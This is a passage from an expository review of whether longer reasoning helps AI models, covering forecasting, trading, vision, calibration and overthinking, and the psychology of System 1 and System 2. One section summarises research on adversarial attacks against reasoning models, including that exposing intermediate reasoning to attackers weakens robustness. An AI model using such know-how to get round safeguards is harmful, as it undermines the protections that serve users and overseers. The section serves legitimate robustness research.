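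*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the clearest positive results. AI agents forecast 330 news events from the first three months of 2026, working through the period day by day with a searchable archive of articles published up to the simulated date. The researchers ran GPT-5.5 at all five of its effort settings. Its accuracy rose up to the second-highest setting and then levelled off, and a version of the Brier score for questions with many possible outcomes showed a similar trend. At the highest setting, its top answer was right about 25 per cent of the time, which is better than it sounds because the questions had no list of options to choose from.

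The gain may not come from thinking alone, since GPT-5.5 also used its tools much more at high effort. Other tests in *FutureSim* show that accuracy also depends on evidence. Accuracy at the highest setting fell from 24.8 to 17.9 per cent without the daily supply of new articles. When the researchers asked about each event separately on the day before it was decided, an agent that could search freely was right 31.2 per cent of the time, about twice as often as one that got only the results of one search.

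Breaking a question down well may replace some of the reasoning. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) compares two agents built on GPT-5.4, using 90 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. One agent simply thought and searched, and it did markedly worse at low reasoning effort than at medium or high. The other had to divide each question into factors and search for evidence about each. It did better than the first agent at all three settings, and its performance dropped only a little at low effort. At medium and high effort it ran far fewer searches, so its advantage there didn't come from collecting more material. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 90 questions. The second agent's method is similar to what Bengio and colleagues want from the Explainer.

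*System1-Arena* (2026) compares models that reason with models that answer immediately, in 13 domains. On questions that didn't require acting as an agent, the most accurate models were commercial ones that reasoned. Forecasting was the hardest domain for 25 of the 29 models, and none got more than 61.6 per cent of the forecasts right. The benchmark also tested four open models with reasoning budgets of up to 2,048 tokens. Across all domains, reasoning could raise a model's accuracy while worsening its Brier score.

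Longer reasoning can improve a model's answers but make its probabilities less reliable when its confidence rises faster than its accuracy. For example, a model might get 60 per cent of yes-or-no questions right and assign a probability of 0.6 to each answer it chooses. Its average Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. After some reasoning it gets 65 per cent right but assigns a probability of 0.95 every time. Its score is now 0.65 × 0.05² + 0.35 × 0.95² ≈ 0.32, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by assigning 0.5 to every answer. The reasoning has helped a user who only wants the more likely answer, but not one who needs the probability.

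### Confidence after longer reasoning

Several experiments have found this rise in confidence. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash judged how confident experts were in statements from reports by the IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel. It was 6 per cent too confident on average without reasoning, and 21.3 per cent too confident with a budget of 384 tokens. On a similar set from the International Agency for Research on Cancer, the figure rose from 15.6 to 35.6 per cent with a budget of 320 tokens. The model was compared with the experts' confidence, not with the facts, so part of the excess could be confidence in statements that are true.

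*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) measures calibration on questions that models got wrong at every level of reasoning. It uses expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. From low to high reasoning, this error rose by 7 percentage points for OpenAI's o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. But any rise in confidence increases the error on questions a model always gets wrong and would reduce it on questions the model always gets right, so this result doesn't establish that reasoning harms calibration overall. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) also found that larger reasoning budgets could inflate confidence, but it tested small models on questions designed to trap them and doesn't extend the claim to all models.

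*Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) reports the opposite for tasks with several correct solutions, where the model has to find as many as it can. Models that reasoned at length became less confident as these tasks got harder, while models that reasoned briefly stayed confident even though they missed more of the solutions. This is probably because each new solution shows the model that its previous list was incomplete. On a question with one answer, a model that has already settled on a view may spend the extra time collecting reasons for it.

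Goel and colleagues' forecasting agents kept notes from one day to the next. The agents sometimes treated explanations and lessons they had written earlier as established facts, and then made overconfident mistakes. A model has the same problem when it makes a single guess about a lemma and continues as if it were true. Writing several independent lines of reasoning and combining them should help, and in *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, voting over several attempts improved calibration.

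### Trading shares

Chen and Wang (2026), in *The Price of Thought*, tested whether extra reasoning earns money. On each of 241 trading days in 2024, DeepSeek-Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each scored 100 heavily traded US shares on their likely performance over the next five trading days. A fixed program bought the ten shares with the highest scores, bet against the ten with the lowest and held each position for five days. It deducted 0.1 per cent for every purchase or sale. Each model received price and trading statistics in one version of the test, news articles in another, and articles without names or dates in a third. Within each comparison, only the reasoning effort changed. The models made more than 800,000 predictions.

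The main comparison was between low effort and the least reasoning each model allowed. Low effort earned more in six of the nine combinations of model and input and less in three, but none of the differences was statistically distinguishable from zero. The largest difference was a gain of 0.06 per cent a day for DeepSeek with the trading statistics, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of −0.07 to +0.20 per cent. Over a year of trading, without compounding, that interval runs from a loss of about 18 per cent to a gain of about 49 per cent. Having 800,000 predictions doesn't narrow it much, because all the predictions for one day feed into one portfolio. That leaves only 241 observations, and neighbouring days overlap.

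Chen and Wang ran the same requests three times on 48 of the days to see whether the effects would repeat. With anonymous news, DeepSeek earned less at low effort than without reasoning in all three runs, by an average of 0.09 per cent a day (interval −0.16 to −0.02). This was the only clear result among nine such tests, which makes it weaker evidence of harm. GPT's result with the same input was positive in one run and negative in the other two. At maximum effort, DeepSeek's average return on these days was no higher than without reasoning for any kind of input.

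Chen and Wang conclude that extra reasoning brought no reliable improvement, but they haven't shown that it makes no difference. They hardly tested it with GPT, which at low effort wrote an average of about 92 tokens of reasoning for each batch of 25 shares, or fewer than four per share, according to their token counts. DeepSeek wrote about 22,000 per batch, averaged over its three reasoning settings, so its results are better evidence about longer reasoning.

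Returns after costs are also an indirect measure of predictive accuracy. If reasoning correctly moves a share from fiftieth place to fortieth, the forecast has improved but the program still doesn't buy the share. If it correctly replaces one holding with another that will do 0.15 per cent better, but the sale and purchase cost 0.2 per cent, the swap leaves the portfolio worse off. Returns also depend on the size of price movements. Someone who is right about nine shares that each rise by 0.5 per cent and wrong about one that falls by 10 per cent still loses money. So reasoning could have made the models somewhat better forecasters without the improvement showing up in this experiment.

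The opposite error is also possible. These models came out after 2024, so they may have recalled from their training data how some of the shares performed. Removing names from the articles makes this less likely but, as Chen and Wang acknowledge, doesn't rule it out.

*Quant-Arena* (2026) had agents do research to develop trading strategies, and its scores are consistent with effort having little effect on the quality of a strategy. The highest effort setting scored best for three of the nine models. With about four settings per model, it would do so by chance for about two models if effort made no difference. Some models scored lower at maximum effort. Claude Opus scored 44.3 out of 100 at medium and 41.4 at maximum, and Kimi scored 38.3 at low and 31.9 at maximum. These drops are weak evidence that thinking does harm, because each of the 38 combinations of model and effort ran only once.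 Only one of the 38 strategies beat the market.

### Questions about images

Extra reasoning helped models far less with visual perception than with text and symbols in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model has to count how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86 per cent when they had to be right consistently over repeated tries and closely related questions. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of all wrong answers. The test includes only questions that at least one model had already failed, so it doesn't measure how often models misread ordinary pictures.

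The data processing inequality suggests one reason for the difference. A model first turns a picture into a set of numbers. If those numbers leave out the steam above one mug, no amount of reasoning about them can recover it. If the numbers include the steam but the model missed it, checking again could help. But the model may not check again, because it often treats its first description of the picture as settled.

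*ThinkWise* (2026) sorts 200 wrong answers from each of several models by cause. In some, the model misread the picture and then reasoned from the mistake. In others, its reasoning strayed from the picture and relied on false premises or on what usually appears in similar text. Training a model to decide when to think reduced the first type of error by 8.4 per cent and the second by 6.1 per cent.

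Reasoning can also change how readily a model answers yes. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) compares 12 open models with and without reasoning on tasks about three-dimensional scenes. On three yes-or-no tasks where reasoning raised accuracy, it increased recall (the share of true cases the model recognises) more than precision (the share of its yes answers that are correct). On another task, reasoning lowered accuracy but raised precision.

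Some answers in the same study were only loosely connected to the model's reasoning. Qwen3.5-27B repeatedly misread the heights of some columns and ran out of tokens mid-sentence, but was still credited with a correct answer. Grok 4.20 ended its reasoning by naming the correct option and then gave a different one.

### Reasoning too long about simple questions

Gema and colleagues looked for tasks on which longer reasoning makes models less accurate. In the simplest, they told the model that it had an apple and an orange, added irrelevant mathematical statements or computer code, and asked how many fruits it had. The answer was always two. With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was nearly always right. As its reasoning got longer, its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 per cent with the mathematical distractions and to about 80 per cent with the code. In its written reasoning, the model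 sometimes considered the simple answer and then went back to the distractions, apparently trying to use everything in the prompt.

OpenAI's o3 was more stable on the mathematical version, and it improved on the version with code when the researchers asked for more reasoning. It had trouble with a variant that presented the question in the style of a famous paradox, but did better on that variant when there were more distractions. Gema and colleagues suggest that the familiar style led o3 to respond as if the problem were hard, and that the distractions made the style less recognisable.

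The researchers measured the effect of length in two ways. In the first set-up, they asked for more or less reasoning. In the second, they let each model answer every question five times without any instruction about length, and compared its shorter attempts with its longer ones. The most dramatic result came from the second set-up, where DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on questions with five mathematical distractions fell from 70 per cent in its shortest attempts to 30 per cent in its longest. The length may not have caused the errors, because a model that gets confused early in an attempt may go on for longer as a result. DeepSeek-R1 showed no such decline in the first set-up, where the researchers controlled the length.

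The two set-ups gave opposite results for o3-mini on zebra puzzles, in which the model works out who lives where from a list of clues. Asking for more reasoning raised its accuracy, but its longer attempts at the same puzzle were less accurate than its shorter ones. A developer who saw only the second result might shorten the model's reasoning and make its answers less accurate. For Claude Opus 4 on the fruit question, accuracy fell in both set-ups, which is much better evidence that the extra reasoning caused the drop.

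In a third task, models had to predict grades from data that included misleading features. With more reasoning, some models moved away from sensible initial assumptions and relied on features that looked plausible but had little to do with the grades. A few worked examples largely corrected this. The models could use the right features, but they needed evidence from the examples to identify them, because reasoning alone wasn't enough.

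All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better on these questions. Gema and colleagues designed the tasks to provoke failures, so their results show that longer reasoning can hurt but not how often it does in normal use.

### Resistance to manipulated inputs

Bengio and colleagues also want to use deliberation to defend against people who look for wording that fools the system. OpenAI tested something close to this in January 2025. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) exposed o1-preview and o1-mini to a variety of attacks and varied how long the models reasoned, without giving them special training against these attacks. More reasoning generally made the attacks less successful, and in many cases the success rate fell towards zero. There were important exceptions, including settings where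 more computation didn't make the models more reliable. The researchers also explored new attacks aimed specifically at reasoning models.

A model that answers at once has to recognise a deceptive request in a single pass. With more time, it can restate the request, compare it with its instructions and notice a conflict. The prompt and the model already contain all the information needed to do this, which may be why longer reasoning helps more here than in predicting a share price.

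Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, confirmed the benefit in smaller open models, including versions of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. But they questioned the earlier result's assumption that attackers can't access the model's intermediate reasoning. When attackers could access it, more computation consistently made the models less robust.

This could happen because every extra step is another chance to write something harmful. A model can correct itself before giving its final answer, but if people see every step, one bad step may be enough to cause harm. Developers can hide an ordinary chatbot's reasoning. Scientist AI is supposed to show users its explanations, so its developers would have to check the statements in an explanation for harm as carefully as the answer.

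*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra computation at run time helps more when the parts of an attacked input are similar to the model's training data. In its experiments, reasoning and other simple uses of run-time computation added the most robustness to models that were already fairly robust, and differences in model size didn't explain this. If the hypothesis is right, deliberation will help least at the weak spots it is meant to repair, unless developers first train the network on hostile inputs. Even light training of this kind should increase the benefit of later reasoning.

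### What separates the successes from the failures

Longer reasoning has worked best when the question and the model together contained the necessary information and the model could notice and correct a wrong step, as in a long sum. It doesn't help much with predicting next week's share prices, and it can't recover a visual detail that the model never registered. Agents that search can find missing information, which is probably why GPT-5.5's forecasts of news events improved with more effort while the returns from a fixed set of share data did not.

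The question about the apple and the orange fits this account less well. It contains everything the model needs, and anyone can check the answer. Yet Claude Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned longer, because it kept returning to irrelevant information. So the model also has to identify what is relevant, and longer reasoning gives it more chances to get this wrong.

Questions about harm usually combine parts that longer reasoning can improve with parts that it can't. Suppose a model has to estimate whether answering a request about two household chemicals would lead to an injury. The model has probably learned whether the chemicals react dangerously, and it can check its reasoning against other chemical facts. But it has no information about whether this particular user would mix them, so more thought should leave that probability close to the general rate for such requests. If the model writes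 a persuasive story about the user's intentions, it might move the probability far from that rate. Deliberation would then improve the estimate of the chemical danger but worsen the estimate of the user's behavior, and the final probability could be less accurate than the first guess.

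## System 1 and System 2 in psychology

Bengio and colleagues compare a forward pass to System 1, a label that the psychologist who introduced it no longer uses. The theory behind the label has also changed. Psychologists disagree about how often deliberation corrects intuition, and some doubt that there are two kinds of thinking.

### From a card puzzle to two systems

Four cards on a table show A, D, 3 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. To test the rule that every card with an A has a 3 on its back, you have to turn over A and 7, because only an A paired with a number other than 3 would break the rule. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) reports that about 10 per cent of people choose correctly. Most choose either A alone or A and 3, the cards that the rule mentions.

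In 1975, Peter Wason, who had invented the puzzle, and Jonathan Evans tried a version in which a card with an A must *not* have a 3 on its back. People still tended to choose A and 3, which is the right answer for this version, and they correctly explained that these cards could prove the rule false. With the original rule, they tended to explain the same choice by saying that the cards could prove it true. Wason and Evans suspected that people picked the cards through one process, because the rule mentioned them, and came up with the reasons afterwards through another. They called these Type 1 and Type 2 processes.

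Later theories gave deliberation a larger role. Steven Sloman proposed in 1996 that an associative system and a rule-based system work on a problem in parallel, so a person can feel drawn to two contradictory answers at once. In 1999, Keith Stanovich grouped about a dozen such theories under the neutral labels System 1 and System 2, and by 2004 he had counted 23. He and Richard West used the labels in an influential 2000 article to explain why people who score higher on ability tests solve more reasoning puzzles correctly.

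Kahneman used "System 1" and "System 2" to mean two families of mental activity, not two parts of the brain, and he called the word "system" "a bit misleading". His *Thinking, Fast and Slow* describes the two systems almost as characters, with System 1 constantly making suggestions and System 2 usually accepting them.

### What defines each kind of thinking

Evans and Stanovich define System 2 by its use of working memory and by hypothetical thinking. Working memory holds the small amount of information a person can keep in mind and use at one time. To multiply 17 by 24, for example, someone might keep 340 (17 × 20) in mind while working out 68 (17 × 4). Hypothetical thinking means reasoning about a situation without taking it to be real. Someone who thinks "suppose the train is late" has to keep that supposition apart from what they believe about the train.

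System 1 processes are autonomous, meaning they run whenever something triggers them, and they need little or no working memory. A fluent reader can't look at the word "stop" without reading it. Evans and Stanovich treat the other features people associate with the two systems as tendencies.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defining features | Runs by itself once triggered, without needing working memory | Needs working memory and makes hypothetical thinking possible |
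| Common but not necessary | Fast | Slow |
| | Many processes in parallel | One step at a time |
| | Unconscious | Conscious |
| | Based on associations | Based on rules |
| | Biased answers | Correct answers |
| | Unrelated to cognitive ability | Related to cognitive ability |

Evans has called it a fallacy to attribute all bias to System 1 and all correct answers to System 2. A chess master's first idea may be excellent, and a slow, careful calculation may start from a false assumption. Evans also considers it a fallacy to conclude that an answer came from System 1 because it was fast. People can deliberate quickly and casually or slowly and carefully, but this is a difference of degree within System 2, so Evans and Stanovich don't accept it as evidence that intuition and deliberation lie on a single scale.

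Evans and Stanovich both dropped the System labels and returned to "Type 1" and "Type 2" because "System 1" suggests a single system. "System 1" covers emotional reactions, innate abilities, learned associations and skills practised until they become automatic, and these may have little in common besides autonomy. Many other psychologists have kept the System labels. *Metareasoning* (2025), a review of research on how people monitor their own reasoning, still separates defining features from typical ones as Evans and Stanovich do.

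### The bat-and-ball problem and the classic account

A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. What does the ball cost? Most people first think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1, so 2x + 1 = 1.10 and x = 0.05, or 5 cents.

Kahneman and Shane Frederick attributed the mistake to how naturally $1.10 separates into $1 and 10 cents, according to Drossbucket's *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* (2018). The problem became part of a three-question test of people's tendency to reflect. The essay cites a meta-analysis of 118 studies in which 32 per cent of people solved the bat and ball problem, fewer than solved either of the other two.

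In the classic account, System 1 produces 10 cents by default. The person may accept that answer, or may check it, notice that the total would be wrong, suppress it and calculate again. Psychologists call this kind of theory default-interventionist. Kahneman held a version of it, as do Evans and Stanovich. In this account, people go wrong because they avoid the effort of checking, or because they try to check but lack the ability.

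Some of the evidence comes from experiments in which people judge whether a conclusion follows logically from two statements. In a 1983 study by Evans and two colleagues, 71 per cent of people accepted the argument that no addictive things are cheap and some cigarettes are cheap, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. Only 10 per cent accepted an argument of the same form, that no millionaires work hard and some rich people do, so some millionaires are not rich. Neither conclusion follows, and people seem to have judged each argument partly by whether they believed its conclusion.

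Time pressure, or having to memorise something during the task, makes people's answers less accurate and more influenced by belief. If these conditions only made the problems harder, people might guess more, and both logic and belief would affect their answers less. Evans and Stanovich argue instead that the conditions limit deliberation but leave intuition intact.

### Do the features belong together?

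Some critics deny that thinking divides into two types. Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul argued in 2009 that two-system theories are unclear and rest on weak evidence, and they questioned whether the supposed features of each system always occur together. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer pointed out in 2011 that six features with two values each can combine in 64 ways. If the features came in two fixed sets, only two of those combinations would occur.

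Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) make a similar criticism in *The Insidious Number Two*. They write that nobody has shown a correlation among four features of a process: whether it is conscious, intentional, controllable and efficient (takes little effort). Everyday skills often mix features attributed to System 1 and System 2. An experienced driver changes gear intentionally and can stop halfway, both supposedly System 2 features, but does it with little effort or awareness.

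Evans and Stanovich had already called this kind of criticism a straw man, because no theory they knew of required all the features to occur together. They think one feature that always separates the two types is enough. They repeated the point in a 2018 reply with Gordon Pennycook, Wim De Neys and Valerie Thompson. Melnikoff and Bargh answered that if the defining feature didn't have to occur with any others, it couldn't be used to predict anything. They also quoted passages in which four of the five defenders describe one type as fast, autonomous and undemanding, and the other as slow and demanding.

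The charge that the theory makes no testable predictions seems too strong. If working memory defines System 2, someone's score on a separate memory test should help predict how well they solve problems that need deliberation, and memorising a pattern at the same time should make those problems harder. But Melnikoff and Bargh are right that people easily slip back into assuming the features occur together, even after rejecting that idea. A quick answer isn't necessarily effortless, unconscious or biased. Sherman and Klein (2023) likewise conclude that researchers have to test which of these features a process has.

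### How many people are right at once?

The classic account predicts that people who solve the bat-and-ball problem will usually think of 10 cents first and then correct themselves. To test predictions like this, psychologists ask people to answer the same problem twice, first quickly and then after thinking for as long as they like.

In *Do we de-bias ourselves?*, Raoelison and De Neys (2019) gave 62 people 50 problems like the original. In one, a building's residents have 340 dogs and cats, with 300 more dogs than cats, so the tempting answer is 40 cats and the right one is 20. Participants saw the first sentence of each problem for two seconds, then had two seconds to memorize a pattern of four crosses in a grid. They then saw the whole problem and had five seconds to choose one of four answers. After picking out the pattern from four options, they saw the problem again with no time limit.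 The researchers discarded trials on which someone missed the deadline or chose the wrong pattern.

Bago and De Neys used similar methods in four experiments on reasoning in *Fast logic?* (2017) and seven studies of the bat-and-ball problem in *The Smart System 1* (2019). In both papers, more than half of the correct final answers followed a first answer that was also correct. *Single-Heuristic Reasoning* (2023) describes this share as the "vast majority" in research of this kind. If these correct first answers were intuitive, the people who gave them did not need deliberation to correct a mistake.

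The result looks different in Raoelison and De Neys' experiment if we count only each person's first problem. Fourteen people ended up with the right answer to it, but only five of them (36 per cent) had been right at once. With so few people, the true share could be anywhere from about 13 to 65 per cent. But most of the other nine corrected a wrong first answer only once or twice before they began to give the right answer immediately. Another ten people started with wrong answers, worked out the solution within the first 20 problems and then mostly got it right at once too. The remaining 38 people, 61 per cent of all participants, were mostly wrong throughout, even with unlimited time.

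So the share depends heavily on whether researchers count people or answers. Someone who corrects a mistake on the first of 50 problems and gets the other 49 right immediately has answered 98 per cent of them correctly at once, even though they had to deliberate to find the method. Earlier experience matters for the same reason. Of the 62 people, 26 said they had seen the bat-and-ball problem before, and 17 of those also knew the answer. Raoelison and De Neys report that excluding these 17 didn't change their conclusions.

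Experiments in which people answer each problem only once also suggest that deliberation makes a modest difference. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, cites a very large 2020 study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll of a wide range of classic bias problems. Restricting people's ability to deliberate lowered their accuracy from 62 to 52 per cent. Accuracy should have fallen much further if the right answers had depended entirely on deliberation.

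Defenders of the classic account can reply that five seconds may be enough for some deliberation, particularly in people who are good at arithmetic. De Neys accepts that experiments can't rule this out, because the theory sets no minimum time for deliberation. But he argues that earlier researchers used the same kinds of restriction to support the classic account, and that making them stricter typically hasn't changed the results.

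Frederick and Andrew Meyer, who published 59 more studies related to the problem in 2023, also remain unconvinced that most correct answers are intuitive. The cognitive scientist Nick Byrd discusses their work in *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, and writes that the dispute is about how often people are right without reflecting, and how they do it. When Byrd and colleagues had people think aloud while solving reflection problems, between about 20 and 80 per cent of the correct answers came without reflection, with the higher figures for the bat-and-ball problem.

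Experiments of this kind set up a conflict between two answers and observe which one a person chooses. *Conflict Paradigms Cannot Reveal Competence* (Feiman, 2023) argues that this reveals little about how the process behind the other answer works by itself. A person who chooses 40 cats may have had no idea of the right answer, or may have had a fairly good idea that the wrong answer overrode.

### What starts deliberation and what stops it

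The classic account also has trouble explaining when people start to deliberate. If System 2 starts only when its answer conflicts with System 1's, a person would need the System 2 answer to notice the conflict, but getting that answer already requires deliberation. Running both systems all the time, as in Sloman's theory, avoids this circularity but gives up the saving in effort that makes quick intuition useful.

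De Neys therefore proposes that the conflict arises between intuitions. Someone who has often done similar sums may have an intuition for 5 cents as well as one for 10. If I₁ and I₂ are the strengths of the two intuitions, each between 0 and 1, the person's uncertainty is

U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|.

Deliberation starts when U rises above a threshold and stops when it falls below it again.

Suppose the threshold is 0.7. If 10 cents has a strength of 0.9 and 5 cents a strength of 0.4, the uncertainty is 0.5, and the person answers 10 cents without further thought. If the strengths are 0.7 and 0.6, the uncertainty is 0.9, and the person starts to deliberate. Working through the sum might lower the strength of 10 cents to 0.2 and raise that of 5 cents to 0.95. The uncertainty falls to 0.25, so the person stops and correctly answers 5 cents.

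This would explain why people who answer wrongly often seem to sense that something is wrong. In many experiments, they take longer and feel less confident than when they solve a version in which the obvious answer is correct. The effect does not appear in every study or in every person. In Raoelison and De Neys' experiment, it appeared to shrink as people saw more problems, so repetition may have made them less sensitive to the conflict.

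Practice also has a larger role in this model than in the classic account. De Neys suggests that people first learn most logical and mathematical principles by deliberating, and that repeated use turns them into intuitions of varying strength. The people who needed just one or two corrections fit this idea, although they learned remarkably fast. They may have learned a short cut, such as halving the tempting answer, instead of the algebra. They still had to recognise when to use it, because half of the main problems were control versions where the tempting answer was correct.

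As written, the formula includes only the strengths of the intuitions, whereas Russell and Wefald's rule for when to stop computing also depends on how bad a mistake would be. In De Neys' model, a person with one strong intuition about a dangerous decision would have low uncertainty and might not deliberate at all, unless the danger lowered the threshold for deliberation or triggered a competing intuition.

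### Thinking that defends the first answer

Deliberation can also end by supporting the wrong intuition. Someone who starts with strengths of 0.7 for 10 cents and 0.6 for 5 cents might look for reasons in favour of 10 cents and find one that seems good enough. If that raises the strength of 10 cents to 0.95 and leaves 5 cents at 0.6, uncertainty falls to 0.65. This is below the threshold of 0.7, so deliberation stops even though 10 cents is wrong, because the rule depends on the gap between the strengths and not on which answer is right.

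Wason and Evans already suspected in 1975 that people chose cards because the rule mentioned them, then used deliberation to invent reasons for the choice. Evans and Stanovich write that they know of no case in which someone gave such a bias as the reason for a wrong answer. People who choose these cards justify them by the logic of the task. Their choice may look well reasoned to them, and asking them to explain it won't necessarily reveal the mistake.

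Thompson and colleagues found that people who felt sure of their first answer spent less time rethinking it and were less likely to change it. Evans and Stanovich add that this happens even on problems where confidence is unrelated to accuracy.

Meyer and Frederick tried to make people reconsider their answers to the bat-and-ball problem. In one version, with a total of $110 and a difference of $100, they asked people to consider whether the answer could be $5 before responding. Most still answered $10. In another, they stated that the answer was $5 and told people to enter it, but 23 per cent still got it wrong, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless* (2023). The article suggests a version that pays people for correct answers, in case some were joking, but doubts that this would explain the results.

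Meyer and Frederick conclude that the people who most need to deliberate gain little from whatever deliberation researchers can induce. Their results show that people can keep a wrong answer even when directly asked to reconsider it, but some may not have reconsidered, or may hardly have read the instruction. The card puzzle is better evidence that people deliberate to defend a first answer, because participants gave their reasons. We can't tell from either how often people do this in everyday life.

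Byrd also reports that most people seem to reach 10 cents by subtracting $1 from $1.10, and that they are often aware of doing so. This makes the problem a less clear example of System 1, because the error looks more like a short, conscious calculation from a misread question than an intuition.

### The remaining case for two types

Evans and Stanovich support their case with several consistent kinds of evidence, including the effects of time pressure and memory load, and brain-imaging studies of people judging logical arguments with believable or unbelievable conclusions. When people follow logic against belief, regions of the right prefrontal cortex associated with control become active, and the pattern of brain activity differs from when they follow belief.

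They also point out that on many reasoning problems, people with higher cognitive ability more often give the standard correct answer, while people with lower ability more often give the most common wrong one. This link largely disappears when a familiar setting makes the card puzzle easy. In experiments on believable conclusions, people with higher ability resisted the influence of belief only when specifically instructed to reason logically. So ability seems to matter when a problem requires difficult abstract reasoning and the person is trying to do it.

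Kruglanski and Gigerenzer think a single process can explain such results if it sometimes applies easy rules and sometimes difficult ones. Evans and Stanovich reply that calling both "rules" doesn't show that the same mechanism applies them. *Only One?* (2013), a commentary on Evans and Stanovich's article, objects that their model looks much like the single-process theory they reject. In *Unifying theories of reasoning and decision making* (2023), Hayes, Stephens and Dunn welcome De Neys' departure from the classic account but see little justification for keeping two types of thinking.

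De Neys leaves open whether intuition and deliberation differ in kind or only in degree, and says his criticisms apply to both views. His evidence is about which answers intuition and deliberation can each produce. It weakens the claim that people can reach certain correct answers only by deliberating, but it doesn't show that there is only one kind of process.

### Common ground

Both sides agree that people can answer some questions immediately and work through others step by step, and that the second usually takes more time and effort. They also agree that deliberation sometimes corrects a wrong intuition. De Neys thinks this happens less often than the classic account suggests, but he still finds it in his own experiments. Everyone needs to deliberate on a problem such as 220 × 30 if no answer comes to mind, because they have to remember the result of one step while carrying out the next.

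De Neys and the defenders of two types also agree that practice can turn deliberate reasoning into intuition, and that deliberation doesn't guarantee a correct answer. According to Evans and Stanovich, intuition works well in environments where people have had plenty of practice with useful cues, but badly where no such cues exist or where others, such as advertisers, exploit the cues people respond to for profit.

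Deliberation is most valuable in that last situation, but people may be less likely to deliberate then. If De Neys is right, they start to deliberate when two intuitions of similar strength compete. A skilful advertiser who triggers one strong intuition without a competing one would leave them feeling certain, with no reason to think again.

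## The argument from analogy, and whether a single pass is like System 1

AI researchers who borrowed the labels "System 1" and "System 2" usually cite Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Most of them use "System 1" for a trained network that answers immediately. But they have used "System 2" for at least four different things, so two papers that report progress towards "System 2" may have little in common.

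### What AI researchers have meant by System 2

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) applies the System 1 and System 2 analogy to a program that learned to play Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with a chain of stones. System 1 was a neural network that picked a move without looking ahead, and System 2 was a tree search through possible continuations, like AlphaGo's. The network learned to imitate the search, then guided the next search towards promising moves, and this stronger search gave it better moves to imitate. The researchers compared this to a player whose study of difficult positions improves their intuition, which in turn improves their later study.

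Bengio used "System 2" in a different sense when he began giving talks on "System 2 deep learning" in 2019. AIhub's *#IJCAI2021 invited talks round-up 2* (2021) summarises one of these talks. He thought that deep learning was already good at fast, habitual responses, but that researchers had mostly tested it on data similar to its training data. He wanted networks that could handle new situations by recombining pieces of knowledge and reasoning about causes.

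Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, contrast two equations. E = mc² should hold whatever else changes in the world. An equation by which a country's economy grows 5 per cent a year may fit the data for that country and then fail when circumstances change. They argue that more data and computing power wouldn't be enough to produce knowledge of the first kind, and that networks also need new built-in assumptions, for example that a change in the world usually has a local cause. They also think that System 2 abilities probably existed before language, because crows and their relatives reason surprisingly well. If so, a system could have these abilities without writing anything.

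In *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (2020), Booch, Fabiano and colleagues drew a "very loose parallel" between System 1 and machine learning, and between System 2 and the older tradition of AI that uses logic, planning and explicit symbols. They wanted to combine the two traditions.

With language models, "System 2" came to mean generating text before answering. *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (2023) has a model rewrite a prompt to remove irrelevant material and then answer the rewritten version. In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues count any method as System 2 if the model generates intermediate text before its final answer. They presented it at a 2024 workshop called "System-2 Reasoning at Scale". Researchers soon applied the label to reasoning models too.

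Not everyone accepts written reasoning as enough. *Bridging Reasoning to Learning* (2025) points out that a model writing from left to right can't backtrack, so it may fail on "System-2 tasks" where an early choice matters, unless it also searches. (A reasoning model can at least write that an earlier step was wrong and try again, as DeepSeek-R1 learned to do.)

Researchers disagree about whether an ordinary language model is System 1 or System 2. Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, in *Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI*, give it as an example of a System 1 solver because it relies on past experience. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, calls language models "quintessential System 2 machines" because they write one token at a time and can reason step by step. Roitman reserves "System 1" for models that return a decision, such as whether an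 email is spam, in one or a few forward passes.

| Source | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthony and colleagues | A network choosing a move without looking ahead | Tree search |
| Goyal and Bengio | Intuitive knowledge that is hard to put into words | Causal knowledge that people can put into words and recombine |
| Booch and colleagues | Machine learning | Logic, search and planning with explicit symbols |
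| Yu and colleagues | A language model's direct answer | Any method that writes intermediate text first |
| Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues | A solver that relies on past experience, such as a language model | Reasoning in several steps, including search, logic and chain of thought |
| Roitman | A model that returns a decision in one or a few passes | A language model writing token by token |

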